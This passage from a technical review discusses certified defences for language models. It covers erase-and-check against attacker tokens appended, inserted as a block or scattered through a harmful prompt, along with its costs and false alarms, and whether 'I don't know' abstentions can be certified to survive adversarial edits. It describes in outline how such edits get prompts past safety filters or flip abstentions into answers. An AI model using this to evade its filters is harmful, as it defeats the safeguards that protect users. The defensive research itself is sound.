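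Feizi, one of the developers of erase-and-check, also lists attacks that insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt and attacks that scatter tokens through it. For a received prompt of 30 tokens, of which up to three were added by an attacker, erase-and-check has to check three shortened versions if the added tokens are at the end, 87 if they form a block anywhere, and 4,525 if they are scattered.

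Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues name running time as the main limitation of their method. Accuracy on harmless prompts also falls as the number of erased tokens grows, because each additional check could raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag about 19% of harmless prompts. The guarantee can cover additions of a realistic length, at least at the end of a prompt, but only for prompts that the filter already flags without an attack. The filter does not abstain separately from flagging, so abstentions cannot distort the result.

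### Certifying that "I don't know" persists

The same mathematics could certify some abstentions. For example, a system might use deletion smoothing at a rate of 80% and answer only when one label gets at least 90% of the vote. If no label gets more than 60%, replacing one word can raise a label's share by at most 20 percentage points, to 80%. A single insertion or deletion raises it less, so no single edit can make the system answer. Replacing two words could raise the share to 96%, so the certificate covers only one edit. Huang and colleagues prove upper limits of this kind, but they use them only to show that the second most common label stays behind the first.

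This certifies a vote below a threshold, whereas a chatbot abstains in words. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe a more general scheme, in which a judge checks the model's reply to each noisy copy of the input for some property, which could be abstention. The certificate limits how far the share of replies with that property can fall. But they consider certificates for a model's output hard to obtain in practice, and they certify only safety filters.

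A more basic problem is that a question usually cannot be answered after noise removes 80% of its words, so a good model should abstain on most noisy copies of every question. The majority vote would then be "I don't know" almost everywhere, as with a smoothed image classifier that recognizes nothing under noise. Better training helps the image classifier, but a language model that gets better at recognizing missing information will abstain on even more of the noisy copies.

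Erase-and-check has the same difficulty. A system could abstain whenever the model abstains on the question or on any version with up to d words removed from the end. If the model abstains on the original question, the system is certain to abstain after an attacker appends up to d words. But shortening an answerable question often makes it unanswerable, even though a harmless prompt usually stays harmless when shortened. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" cannot be answered without its last word, so the system would abstain on the full question.

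No published method appears to certify that a language model that answers "I don't know" will still do so after the question is changed. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) bounds how often a model answers and how often those answers are right. Like the ordinary conformal guarantee, these bounds do not cover questions that an attacker has altered. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model abandon an answer partway through its reasoning, proves guarantees that assume a perfect estimate of whether the answer will succeed. Its robustness test adds random noise to that estimate and leaves the question unchanged. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) warns against reading its results as guarantees of correctness or safety.

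*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) comes closest, testing models that may abstain on altered inputs. It computes a lower bound on how often a sample of changes leaves the result intact, which is weaker than a guarantee against the worst change. For the smaller model, BERT, the test required a bound of 99% but used only 100 changes per example. Even 100 successes out of 100 give a bound of 94.8%, so no example could pass, and 528 changes would have been necessary. The version of BERT that could abstain had also abstained on 28 of the 30 examples before any change. These counted as uncertified, so the test measures only whether answers persist. In a separate test, the larger language model abstained on 55.0% of clean inputs but only 43.3% of adversarial ones, so the changes may have turned some of its abstentions into answers.
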